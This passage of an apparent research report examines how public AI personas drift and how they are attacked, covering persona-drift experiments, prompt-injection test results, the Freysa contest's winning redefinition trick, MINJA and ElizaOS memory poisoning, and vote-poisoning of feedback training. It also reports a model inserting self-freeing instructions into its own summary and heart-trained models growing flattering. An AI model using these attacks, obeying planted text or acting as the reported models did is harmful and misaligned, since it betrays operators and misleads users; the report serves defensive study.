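Fraile Navarro obtained the clearest result with the agent Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. Paul had 37 failures in 40 sessions without a repeated description and none in 20 sessions with one.

Before the test message, each session received 1, 3, 7 or 15 "heartbeats", automatic messages that prompt an agent to check for work. More heartbeats did not lead to more failures. Without the description, all ten sessions failed after one heartbeat, as did all ten after 15. With the description, even 15 heartbeats caused no failures. Putting the description back stopped the failures in all ten sessions.

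Losing the description did not always cause drift, however. In 20 sessions where a conversation with a person, full of references to Paul, replaced the heartbeats, the agent never treated Paul as somebody else. The history was apparently enough to maintain the character for a while. But the two conditions differed in content as well as in who was talking, so it's unclear whether the automation itself caused the drift or the heartbeats simply contained nothing about Paul.

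In the original incident, the agent went back to chatting normally after the user contradicted it, but the same contradiction restored normal conversation in only 13 of 37 failed sessions. Fraile Navarro then asked agents that seemed to have recovered, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 still spoke as Paul, and the others typically said they were Claude. Among agents that had kept the description, 17 of 17 spoke as Paul. Fraile Navarro devised the scoring scheme behind these counts after coders disagreed about answers mentioning both names. The scheme fixed in advance gave similar results, 0 of 18 and 15 of 17, so the choice of scheme hardly matters.

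A related test removed Paul's name from the user's message. None of the ten agents then seemed confused, but all ten identified themselves as Claude when asked. An operator who read only their other replies would have noticed nothing wrong. Drift may also have gone undetected in the 20 sessions that a human conversation had apparently protected, because those sessions were scored on visible confusion.

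### When to remind a model, and of what

Keeping the persona description in the system prompt does not prevent every kind of drift. In an experiment by Leins and colleagues, four models played students with ADHD who told a friend about their day at school, and the description stayed in the system prompt throughout. AI judges rated the assigned behaviour on a clinical scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 within 28 turns.

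Supplying the full persona description again slowed the later decline by 35–38%, and a two-sentence instruction to remember the persona slowed it by 22–27%. Each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply, and its effect wore off quickly. When the reminder was the full description, scores fell by about five points over stretches without a reminder and rose slightly over stretches with one.

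The researchers also tried intervening only after the scores had dropped by a set amount. This worked no better overall than intervening on a fixed schedule, perhaps because the student had to drift before each intervention. It also took more interventions, typically four or five per conversation compared with three on the fixed schedule.

The reminder's content made much more difference. In one version, a second model read the latest ratings and wrote a few sentences about which behaviours had become too weak or too strong. This slowed the decline by 87%. However, it also hinted to the student model how it would be scored, because the ratings came from the same 18 questions that the researchers used to measure success. It is unclear whether the student seemed more convincing in other respects. The result suggests that an operator could keep Pip in character better by telling it "you have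 stopped making jokes about seagulls" than by pasting in the whole description again, provided that something checks whether Pip is still making the jokes.

### Conversations between two models

Public personas also interact with other bots. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each reply into an embedding and compared the final embeddings to find where the conversations ended up. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversations started out alike and ended in a region typical of that model, whatever the topic. The researchers compare these regions to attractors, the states in which a physical system settles.

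In mixed pairs, each model usually moved towards its partner. Call model A's usual endpoint *s*ᴀ, its partner's *s*ʙ, and the place where A ended up in the mixed debate *m*. The pull on A is then:

α = (*m* − *s*ᴀ) · (*s*ʙ − *s*ᴀ) / |*s*ʙ − *s*ᴀ|²

A value of 0 means A did not move towards its partner, and 1 means it moved the whole way. Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67. Claude Haiku's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself, and other models passed on a habit of flattery.

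This resembles the leakage that Li and colleagues saw between two copies of LLaMA 2, and it may explain why Claudius and its chief executive ended up talking about "eternal transcendence" in their night-long exchanges. A persona that answers other bots could pick up their way of talking even if nobody attacks it. Besides moving toward their partner, models also shifted in directions unrelated to it, by around 0.8 of the distance between the two endpoints. Twenty turns is also too short to show that a conversation would stay where it ended.

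### Gradual fading or a lost anchor

| Study | Persona description | Length | Course of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | In the system prompt | 8 rounds | Falls on average round by round |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | In the system prompt | Over 100 rounds | Fades towards the default assistant |
| Reani and colleagues | In the system prompt | 100 turns | Fades towards the default, at very different speeds |
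| Leins and colleagues | In the system prompt | 28 turns | Falls, with brief recoveries after reminders |
| *The Assistant Axis* | None | Up to 15 turns | Follows the latest message |
| *ContextEcho* | None | Up to 2,484 user turns | Present early, then roughly level |
| Fraile Navarro | Kept or removed | 1 to 15 heartbeats | Near its maximum after one heartbeat without the description |

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Fraile Navarro counted failures such as speaking of Paul as another person, so an agent that still called itself Paul but had lost half of Paul's humour would have passed. Leins and colleagues used a scale that measures such partial losses. Both results can therefore be true: a model keeps the persona's name but gradually loses its manner while the description is in place, and it can lose the name too if the description disappears.

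The smooth curves may also be misleading, because they are averages over many conversations. If every character collapsed suddenly, but at a different turn in each conversation, the average would still decline gradually. Plots of single conversations would help show whether the decline is gradual or sudden, but the published results rely mainly on averages.

Fading seems to have a floor. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift levels off. They tested whether models playing customers kept to their assigned goals, and measured how far each model's predictions for the next word diverged from those of GPT-4.1. They describe the divergence *D* at turn *t* as:

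*D*ₜ₊₁ = *D*ₜ + *g*(*D*ₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

Here *g* is the model's systematic tendency to move up or down, η is random noise, and δ is the effect of a reminder. If *g* pushes large divergences back down, *D* stays near a stable level. For Llama 3.1 8B, they estimated that level at 20.4, or 17.6 with reminders at turns 4 and 7. However, the runs lasted only about ten turns, and a line fitted to such a short series tends to show a pull back towards the middle even if none exists.

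The hundred-round studies also support the idea that drift has a limit, but for a different reason. Once a character has faded into the default assistant, it cannot fade further, at least while users keep asking for ordinary help. The students with ADHD were still declining at turn 28, but they may not have reached their limit yet.

Lost attention could explain why characters fade while the description is still in the context, and why repeating the description helps. It doesn't explain why Paul held firm through 15 heartbeats, or why drift in coding sessions appeared early and then stopped growing. Those findings are more consistent with the model responding mainly to what it has just read. Whichever explanation is right, a missing description did the most damage in these experiments, and an operator can detect one by logging what the harness sends to the model on every turn.

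### Crowds, hostile users and elapsed time

The users in these experiments were scripts or other models, except in the programming sessions, where real developers worked with an agent and had good reason to keep it useful. None of the studies tested a thread with many strangers, some sincere and others trying to provoke an embarrassing reply to share. The finding that the latest message largely determines a model's position suggests that one provocative stranger could shift a persona within a turn, and that the next sensible question might bring it back. This is a guess, because the finding comes from conversations with a single simulated user.

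The experiments also include almost no hostile users. The jailbreaks in *The Assistant Axis* were mostly single prompts taken from a collection, and the people who wrote them could not see the replies and adjust. Users on X can read the persona's replies, copy one another and return the next day.

None of these experiments tested the effect of elapsed time. Fraile Navarro sent the heartbeats in quick succession, and simulated conversations don't take months. The hundred-round tests do have many turns, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues note that they are longer than 99.99% of the conversations in a large collection of real chats. But Grok threads most often have only three turns. With conversations that short, any slow change in the persona would have to carry over from one to the next, and none of the experiments followed a persona across conversations.

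## Attack tests: prompt injection through comments and memory

Attack tests cover some of what the drift experiments left out. In some tests, people or programs try thousands of times to make a model disobey its operator. In others, an attacker plants text in one session to change what someone else reads in a later session. Most of the agents tested handle email, code or payments, so the measured success rates are only a rough guide to how often attacks would work on a public character such as Pip.

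### Why a comment can act as an instruction

A harness gives the model one long sequence of text. Markers in the text identify the system prompt, the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and search results. But the model processes these markers the same way it processes the rest of the text, and nothing forces it to follow instructions in one part and treat another part only as information. It has only learned from examples to give some parts more weight.

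A model also seems to judge where text came from by its style. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell), summarised in Willison's *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* (2026), describes attacks using user messages written in the style of a model's private reasoning. Models such as gpt-oss-20b could mistake these messages for their own thoughts and drop a safety rule. Rewording the messages to remove the style but keep the meaning cut the average attack success rate from 61% to 10%, though a person would hardly notice the difference. Anyone who comments on a public account controls the comment's style as well as its content.

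Developers respond by training models to rank their sources, so that the operator's instructions outrank a user's and text from a web page is treated only as information. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes one way to do this. OpenAI trained a model, also called GPT-Red, to attack other models. It earned a reward whenever it caused a valid failure, and the defending models earned one for resisting the attack while still completing their original task. Without the second condition, a defending model could earn the reward by refusing everything, which would make it useless. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6.

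The training works up to a point. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of attack OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought", which succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but succeeds less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. But training can only use attacks that a person or program has already found, while the public can type anything. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

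Ranking sources is also harder for a persona than for a coding agent, because a persona is supposed to do some of what strangers ask. If a passenger tells Pip to answer in rhyme, Pip should probably do it, but it shouldn't follow an instruction to announce that the ferry is sinking. Both instructions come from the same source, so the model has to work out what the operator would allow.

Some harmful text contains no instructions. *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?* (Antipov, 2026) describes how Hal Triedman, Tingwei Zhang and Vitaly Shmatikov of Cornell University tested short insertions in user comments. They intercepted the text on its way to an AI search agent and changed a fragment of it, without posting anything on Reddit. A brief plug for a restaurant in a discussion of food near Austin made the model recommend it, and another insertion got a nonexistent dating app into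 an answer. The models often gave more weight to how closely a passage matched the wording of the question than to whether the source was reliable. Teaching a model to ignore commands in comments won't help much against this, since the comment only has to look like an answer.

### What the laboratories count as success

OpenAI reports direct and indirect attacks separately. Each test environment specifies what counts as a successful attack and which text GPT-Red controls, such as part of a file, an email or a banner on a web page.

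TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) says that OpenAI, in an update on 3 August 2026, reported failure rates for GPT-5.6 Sol of about 0.05% against direct attacks and 3.77% against indirect ones. Two other models in the family, Terra and Luna, failed against 3.32% and 2.94% of indirect attacks. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones, which means it failed against about 0.01% and 0.21%.

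On a public account, the harness can determine whether an attack is direct or indirect. A comment that tags the persona will usually reach the model as the user's message, but the rest of the thread might arrive in that same message or as the result of a lookup. So neither of OpenAI's two rates clearly applies to a reply bot. The remoteli.io bot combined the operator's instruction with the stranger's tweet, which left the model little basis for ranking one above the other.

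The security company Gray Swan runs a different kind of test, which counts an attack as successful if planted text causes a harmful action, such as stealing or destroying data or spending money without permission. Gray Swan reports the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, so its rates look much worse than the per-attempt rates.

| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, direct | 0.05% of attempts succeeded |
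| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, indirect | 3.77% of attempts succeeded |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, direct | About 0.01% of attempts succeeded |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, indirect | About 0.21% of attempts succeeded |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 15 attempts per scenario | 27.0% chance of at least one success |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 15 attempts per scenario | 8.5% chance of at least one success |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% success rate |
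| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% success rate |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | No successes |

The Gray Swan rows are safest to compare within one company, because OpenAI's results come from 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan selected from contests in early 2026, and Anthropic's may come from a different selection.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes, but also warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some kinds of malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists pasted text in user messages among the behaviours that developers may need to handle. If the warning and this behaviour are connected, an operator whose harness pastes a whole thread into the user's message should be careful with this model, even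 though its overall scores improved.

An embarrassing sentence alone would not count as a successful attack in any of these tests, though it is often the only damage an attack does to a persona. An attack could make Pip insult its passengers publicly and still be scored as a success for the defender because it stole nothing. However, an account that can only publish short replies has no files to leak or payments to make, so many of the tested attacks would achieve nothing against it.

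One of OpenAI's tests is closer to a persona's situation. An agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board, where messages apparently left by other agents encouraged it to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% isn't an estimate of how often it would happen in ordinary use. GPT-5.6 Sol failed only 3.77% of the time in the other indirect tests, so the rate depends at least as much on the test as on the model.

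### From a success rate to a chance of failure

A low rate per attempt can still mean a high chance that some attempt succeeds. Suppose every attack succeeds with the same probability *p*, and no attempt affects any other. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At GPT-5.6 Sol's direct rate, *p* is 0.0005, so the chance of at least one success in 2,000 attempts is 1 − (0.9995)²⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. At the indirect rate of 3.77%, 60 attempts are enough for a 90% chance. At Astra's indirect rate, 60 attempts give a 12% chance, and reaching 90% takes about 1,100 attempts.

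If one serious hidden instruction reaches Pip every day, the operator should expect a failure within about two months on Sol's figures. On Astra's figures, reaching the same level of risk would take about three years. That is a big improvement, but a persistent persona may well still be running in three years.

The formula also helps interpret tests in which every attack failed. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email an OpenClaw agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 and get it to reveal a secret. According to Willison, some 2,000 people made about 6,000 attempts, and all of them failed. A success rate *p* as high as about 0.05% would still produce 6,000 straight failures 5% of the time. The test therefore can't rule out that rate, which would give a 63% chance of at least one successful attack in the next 2,000 attempts. Willison says 6,000 failures don't guarantee anything against a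 more sophisticated attacker, and he still advises against using such a model where an injection could do irreversible damage.

### Why the formula can mislead

The assumption that attempts are independent is wrong, and Anthropic's own figures show by how much. VentureBeat reports a test of Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, without safeguards, in which a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The formula predicts that eight attempts should bring the chance of at least one success to 79%. In the test, it was 78.6% after 200 attempts. (With safeguards it was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the attack failed all 200 times.)

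The likely reason is that scenarios differ. If attacks succeeded 89% of the time in a fifth of the scenarios and never in the rest, the average success rate would be 17.8%, but even after 200 attempts the attacker would have succeeded in only a fifth of the scenarios. In general, if *p* varies between targets, putting the average into the formula overstates what an attacker gains by repeatedly attacking a single target.

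This is less reassuring for a public persona than it sounds, because people try many different attacks, drop the ones that fail and copy the ones that work, as they did with Tay's "repeat after me". Once someone finds a weakness, *p* for the next attempt can jump from a fraction of a percent to near certainty.

Attackers also adapt to defences, which most published tests have not allowed for. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a group with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, studied this problem using 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defences reworded the prompt, retrained the model, filtered its input or output, or hid a test signal in the prompt to reveal whether the model had been hijacked. For most of them, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero.

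The team then attacked each defence with knowledge of how it worked. They used automated search, reinforcement learning and gradient-based methods, adjusting each attack based on the results of the last. They broke most of the 12 defences more than 90% of the time. They also ran a contest with over 500 human participants, who beat every defence they faced. The original developers' measurements may have been accurate, but they had mostly tested against a fixed list of old attacks that weren't adapted to the defence.

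The 90% figure doesn't transfer to Astra or Opus 5.5, because the paper tested published research defences and current commercial models have had much more training. It does mean that a measured success rate depends on how skilled the attacker is. OpenAI built a copy of the arena from the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) and compared GPT-Red with human attackers there. Against the same model, GPT-5.1, humans found a successful attack in 13% of scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%.

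That comparison also raises a doubt about the newer figures. GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.05% is its failure rate against GPT-Red, whose attacks OpenAI had used to train it. OpenAI kept the test environments out of training, but an attacker using different methods might succeed more often. Astra's improvement on the Gray Swan attacks, from 27.0% to 8.5%, is reassuring because those attacks came from outside the company.

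An adaptive attacker can also hide most of the attempts from the operator by practising on a copy of the system. Andon Labs had installed a vending machine run by an AI agent, Vendy, in OpenAI's office. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. GPT-Red refined its attacks in the simulation, then used them on the real agent, where it lowered the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth more than $100 and offered it for 50 cents too, and cancelled another customer's order. The machine's own records would not have shown the failed attempts in the simulation. Someone attacking a persona can often do the same by privately running a similar model with a copy of the system prompt. Where the operator publishes the prompt, as xAI does, the copy can be exact.

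Tests can miss attacks that fall outside their definition of prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned an evaluation of auto mode, a feature of its coding agent Claude Code in which a second model checks actions before they run. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded. Weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack on the same feature that tricked the agent into running harmful code hidden in an archive. He said it worked 80% of the time. A reader pointed out to Willison that this wasn't really prompt injection, because the model never followed a planted instruction, and Willison agreed. The attack therefore didn't contradict the test result, but it could still compromise a user's computer.

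Operators can respond too, and this pushes the risk down. If the rate changes over time, the formula becomes one minus the product of all the separate chances of failure:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

Suppose Pip faces 30 indirect attacks while running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the ferry company then switches it to Astra for the next 30. The chance of at least one success is about 70%, compared with 90% without the switch. Nearly all of that 70% comes from the first 30 attacks, because an upgrade can't undo replies people have already read.

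Patches also tend to block one attack route at a time. Anthropic had restricted which web addresses Claude could open, so that a malicious page couldn't get it to send out private information inside an address. Ayush Paul found that Claude could still follow links on a page it had already opened, and built a site where the choice of links spelled out the user's details. Anthropic then removed that ability. An operator who fixes such flaws quickly may stay ahead of most attackers, but any reported value of *p* applies to the system as it was on the day of the test.

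### Freysa's 482 messages

Freysa was a public persona whose only job was to resist persuasion. Its anonymous developers launched it in November 2024, put it in charge of a pot of cryptocurrency and told it never to transfer the money. It had one function for approving a transfer and one for rejecting it. Anyone could pay to send it a message. The first message cost $10, the price rose by 0.78% with each message, and most of each fee went into the pot. The conversation was public, so new contestants could read the earlier failed attempts.

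People pretended to be security auditors, argued that the money was in danger, and tried to find loopholes in Freysa's instructions. In all, 195 people took part, and the 482nd message won about $47,000 after the first 481 failed.

The winning message claimed to start a new session with new rules. It told Freysa that the function for approving a transfer was for incoming money, then offered a $100 donation. Under those definitions, approving the transfer didn't break the rule against giving money away, and Freysa called the function. The rule was clear enough, but a stranger could redefine the words in it. In this report's terms, the message was a direct prompt injection with some manipulation. The false session text acted as an instruction, and the friendly offer gave Freysa a reason to follow it.

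One success in 482 attempts is a rate of 0.2%, but that figure is nearly useless as a forecast. Even if the messages had been independent and equally good, a single win at the end would be consistent with any rate from about 0.005% to 0.8%. The messages weren't equally good. By the end each one cost more than $400, which would have discouraged casual attempts and encouraged careful ones, and the winner had hundreds of failures to learn from.

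Unlike Freysa, a reply account charges nothing for messages, so it will get many more lazy attempts. There is usually no prize beyond a funny screenshot. Freysa also ran on a 2024 model, and the 6,000 failed attempts in the email contest suggest that the same crowd would find a current model much harder to beat.

Only the model's judgement protected Freysa's money. Ordinary code could have capped the transfer or required a second approval, though that would have spoiled the game. Meta's support chatbot had a similar weakness. Willison writes that in 2026 hackers took over prominent Instagram accounts by asking the chatbot to link a new email address to each account. He thought this barely qualified as prompt injection, since the chatbot had the power to do what they asked.

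### How one person's comment reaches another person's reply

All of these attacks affect the conversation in which they take place. With memory poisoning, the damage can appear after the attacker has left, when somebody else asks a question.

Prompt injection through memory takes four steps. First, somebody posts a comment. Second, the harness saves it, or the model writes a note based on it. Third, a different person later asks something, and the harness looks for saved records that might help, typically by comparing embeddings and choosing the records closest to the new question. Fourth, the model reads the chosen records together with the question and answers using both.

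The attacker therefore needs a record that resembles the questions it is meant to affect. Pip, for example, would retrieve a note that began "When passengers ask about refunds" whenever a passenger asked about refunds. A false line in one of void's permanent notes could affect every reply, whatever the question.

In 2025, Shen Dong and colleagues used MINJA, short for Memory Injection Attack, to show that an ordinary user can do this without access to the database. They attacked agents that answered questions about medical records, shopped online or answered general knowledge questions. Each agent saved past questions with its reasoning and consulted similar cases when a new question came in. All users shared the same memory.

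In the medical test, the attacker tried to make the agent look up the wrong patient. The attacker asked an innocent-looking question about one patient and added a line of guidance that led the agent to reason its way to another patient's records. Because the agent produced the false reasoning itself, it saved the reasoning as a normal case. The attacker then repeated the question, shortening the guidance each time until none was left. The final record contained an ordinary question followed by the false reasoning. When another user asked about the first patient, the agent found this record and copied its reasoning.

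In tests, the attack got the bad reasoning into memory more than 95% of the time. Once it was there, other users' questions about the target led to the attacker's result more than 70% of the time on average. The final record would have been hard to detect with a filter that searches comments for commands.

However, the conditions of that test favoured the attacker. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) repeated the medical attack on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B while varying what was already in memory. The attack became much less effective when the memory contained many legitimate records, because the bad record had to compete with them. The paper also tested a defence that gave each record a trust score and discarded the doubtful ones. A strict threshold rejected every record, and a lenient one let subtle attacks through.

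A persona with months of genuine conversations might therefore be harder to poison than a new one, but only on subjects those conversations covered. Pip may have thousands of records about timetables and none about passengers bringing parrots, so a single planted record about parrots would be the only one on that subject.

The ElizaOS attack, in which text from Discord changed an agent's behaviour on X, was cruder but had more serious consequences. The attacker wrote a message that looked like part of the system's own records, with an instruction to send all payments to a particular account. ElizaOS stored it in the shared history. When another user later asked the agent to send cryptocurrency to someone, the agent sent it to the attacker. Checking that user's request would not have exposed the attack, because the request was honest.

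The same researchers built a benchmark of more than 150 cryptocurrency tasks and over 500 attacks. Planted memories were more effective than instructions in the current prompt, and warnings in the system prompt gave little protection against them. Additional training helped more, at least on single-step tasks. Models seem to give more weight to text that looks like their own history than to a stranger's new message, which would explain both results.

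A later 2026 study that Willison describes supports this. Researchers led a model to include a harmful plan in its private reasoning, then passed the encrypted reasoning to another model. Models were much more likely to follow instructions that reached them this way. The laboratories have since blocked the method, and public commenters couldn't have used it directly. But a persona's memory is similar to private reasoning, since much of it consists of notes that the model wrote.

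Companies have already started trying to plant memories in AI assistants for commercial reasons. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported finding more than 50 prompts from 31 companies that told the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Most were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. Finding these attempts doesn't show that they worked. The prompts targeted private assistants, where a poisoned memory affects only the person who clicked, but the same instruction in a public persona's shared memory could affect everyone who asks it for a recommendation.

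Planted text can also spread without a memory store. Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a document that made Microsoft's Copilot for Word copy them into any new document it drafted from the first one, and from there into others. Something similar could happen to a reply bot. If Pip quotes a planted instruction in a reply, the instruction comes back under Pip's name the next time the harness fetches the thread. Nobody seems to have tested whether this makes a persona more likely to obey the instruction, but the findings on trusted history suggest it might.

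Memory also lets one successful attack cause harm repeatedly. The exposure formula covers how many attempts it takes to get one success. With memory, the size of the damage depends on how long the bad record stays stored and how often Pip retrieves it. Suppose Pip answers 500 questions a day, the record matches one in 50 of them, and the model follows it 70% of the time. One successful comment then gives seven passengers a day a wrong answer, or about 200 a month. Each passenger sees one odd reply and has no way of knowing about the others.

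### The persona in the summary

Text that works like an injection can even come from the model itself. In September 2026, Willison quoted an OpenAI report about a model in training that was updating software. During compaction, the model added unrelated "additional instructions" to its summary. It wrote that the summary's reader, which would be the model itself, was "freed from the roles and identities that bind other chatbots", owed no obedience to companies or governments, should see the user as an equal, and would defend human art and the natural world.

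The model kept working on the software without mentioning the new character, and a later summary left the character out. OpenAI saw no difference in behaviour. It observed such cases extremely rarely, and in a separate training run from the one that produced Astra.

The passage resembles jailbreak prompts long shared online, so the model may have been reproducing a familiar kind of text, though OpenAI's quoted account doesn't establish where it came from. For a persona's operator, the passage's location in the summary is more worrying than its content, because after compaction the model has no other record to check the summary against. If an invented character survived there, it would remain in the context alongside the assigned one for every reply until the next compaction, and a filter that inspected only the public's comments would miss it.

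## Studies of models that learn from public feedback

A planted comment affects the model only while it remains in the context or memory, but a change to the model's weights affects every later conversation. Public feedback can change the weights in three ways. Developers can use ratings as a reward, training the model to write the kind of reply people have liked. They can train it on conversations to predict what users or the persona wrote. Or they can select for engagement by training it on the replies that drew the most attention.

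Most reply bots don't learn while they are running. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes how providers collect feedback and update their models periodically. If a group upvoted Pip's rudest replies in March, the votes might have no effect until a new version came out in June, when Pip would become ruder to everybody on the same day.

Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a coding assistant that learns from its users' behaviour and gets a new version every five hours. *Position* (2026) argues that deployed agents should keep learning from feedback, because waiting for staff to decide on each update wastes that feedback. For a public persona, faster updates would leave less time to notice a hostile campaign before it affected the model.

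### BlenderBot 3 and the trolls

In August 2022, Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States to try learning from the public. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a plan to improve the chatbot using people's conversations and ratings, in large batches rather than during the chats. The paper mentions Tay as an example of what hostile users might do.

In the companion paper *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to learn from helpful users and ignore trolls. They trained a small program to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using labels from simulated users who each supplied about ten messages. Half the users were helpers who labelled everything correctly, and the other half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time in the main test.

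The best method divided the data into parts, trained a model on all but one, and used that model to check the labels in the part left out. If a user's labels differed from the model's too often, the method discarded everything from that user. It then removed doubtful labels from the remaining users. This cut the error rate from 31% to 12%, compared with 8% for a perfect filter that removed exactly the false labels.

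Filtering failed against one kind of troll, the "gaslight troll", which sent only subtly offensive messages and marked them all as safe. Filtering raised the error rate in that test from 21% to 28%, perhaps because the data contained no correctly labelled messages of the same kind.

The half-and-half split was an assumption. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), Meta's analysis of the real conversations, classed about 30% of participants as adversarial or toxic. A conversation counted if safety software flagged more than 5% of its messages, a somewhat arbitrary cut-off. People who insulted the bot didn't necessarily lie in their ratings. In hostile conversations, paid reviewers judged 80.9% of the replies that users had liked to be good, compared with 76.6% of replies with no rating.

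The troll filter helped much less on this real data. Xu and colleagues used the ratings to train a reward model, a program that predicts whether people would call a reply good. It was right 80.7% of the time when trained on unfiltered ratings and 82.0% when trained on filtered ones. When trained on ratings from paid reviewers, it was right 88.8% of the time with about a quarter as many ratings.

They also trained a smaller version of the bot on the conversations. Training on all the users' messages lowered its score on the reward model from 83.3% to 79.0%. Training on all the bot's messages raised it slightly, to 84.2%. The score rose to 90.4% when the reward model sorted the bot's replies into good and bad before training, and the training discouraged the bad ones. In a separate evaluation, people rated 94.4% of the finished model's replies as good, compared with 85.3% of the original's.

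This is encouraging for an operator who wants to retrain a persona on its own replies, if the operator can sort them reliably first. But the troll filter would probably work poorly on a public reply account, because it needs several ratings from each person to detect a pattern. More than three-quarters of the Grok users in Bobek and colleagues' sample had called on Grok only once.

### Hearts from real users

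Meta later used ratings as a reward on a much larger scale. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would leave a heart on a reply. They then trained Llama 3 70B to score well on predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety together. In a live test, users got one of three versions, which differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

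The version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them than the version that gave them no weight. The absolute increase was small, because only about one reply in 1,000 got a heart to begin with. The heavily weighted version's helpfulness score fell by 16%. A lighter weight increased hearts by 9.7% and lowered helpfulness by 4%.

Training on hearts also made the model write "bye" more often. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The share of replies with "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily trained version, which sometimes repeated it turn after turn to people who weren't leaving. Both heart-trained versions wrote about half as many follow-up questions and had a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and casual companionship.

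This experiment is the most relevant of these to a persona with a "like" button, because real people used the retrained model. Their feedback was only occasionally adversarial, but the model's manner still changed in a way its developers didn't want. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones, so hearts would do little to discourage a persona from making things up. However, the chats were private, and the hearts came from the people who asked the questions. On a public account, onlookers can like a reply too, and they may enjoy an insult that the person who asked did not.

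### A single user's votes

Hillel and colleagues studied what one malicious user could do using only prompts and votes. The user can't write the model's replies, but can make a false one likely. In one test, the attacker told the model to flip a coin and say that a "wag" is an African jungle animal that likes apples if it landed heads, or that no such species exists if it landed tails. The attacker upvoted the false answer whenever it came up.

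The coin flip matters because this kind of training has the most effect on an answer that the model gives about half the time. If the model never gave the false answer, the attacker would have nothing to upvote, and if it always did, an upvote would change little.

The researchers simulated the resulting votes and mixed 200 of them with 1,800 ordinary ratings. After training on the mixture, a 7-billion-parameter model chose the false statement about wags in 51% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. When the attacker also put the question "What is a Wag?" after the coin-flip instruction, the model chose the false statement 65% of the time. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check of the model's abilities would not have revealed the damage.

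Adding honest ratings gave little protection. In a test with false financial news, a model trained on 100 malicious votes among 10,000 honest ones gave the false answer 73% of the time, up from 34% before training. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the malicious votes all push the model in the same direction, while the honest ratings are mostly about other things and so don't counteract them.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words, as a persona does. With up to 5,000 ratings, its answers about wags and the news reverted to its earlier knowledge. In a preliminary test with 5,000 malicious votes out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time. The exception was insecure code, which appeared in 60% of open-ended answers after only 200 malicious votes. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model more likely to do something it can already do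 than to teach it a new fact.

If they are right, voters would find it harder to teach Pip that a ferry route exists than to make it sarcastic, since any language model can already be sarcastic. Nobody tested this on a persona's tone, and the researchers didn't attack a live service, where the developer might limit how many votes count from each account.

Misleading feedback doesn't always do this much harm. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026), an agent learned from simulated users who gave it a score and a written comment after each task. Its test result improved from 21.30 to 28.95 even when 80% of the comments were deliberately misleading. However, the scores were not falsified, whereas the attack in *LLM Hypnosis* corrupted the ratings.

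### Popular posts as training text

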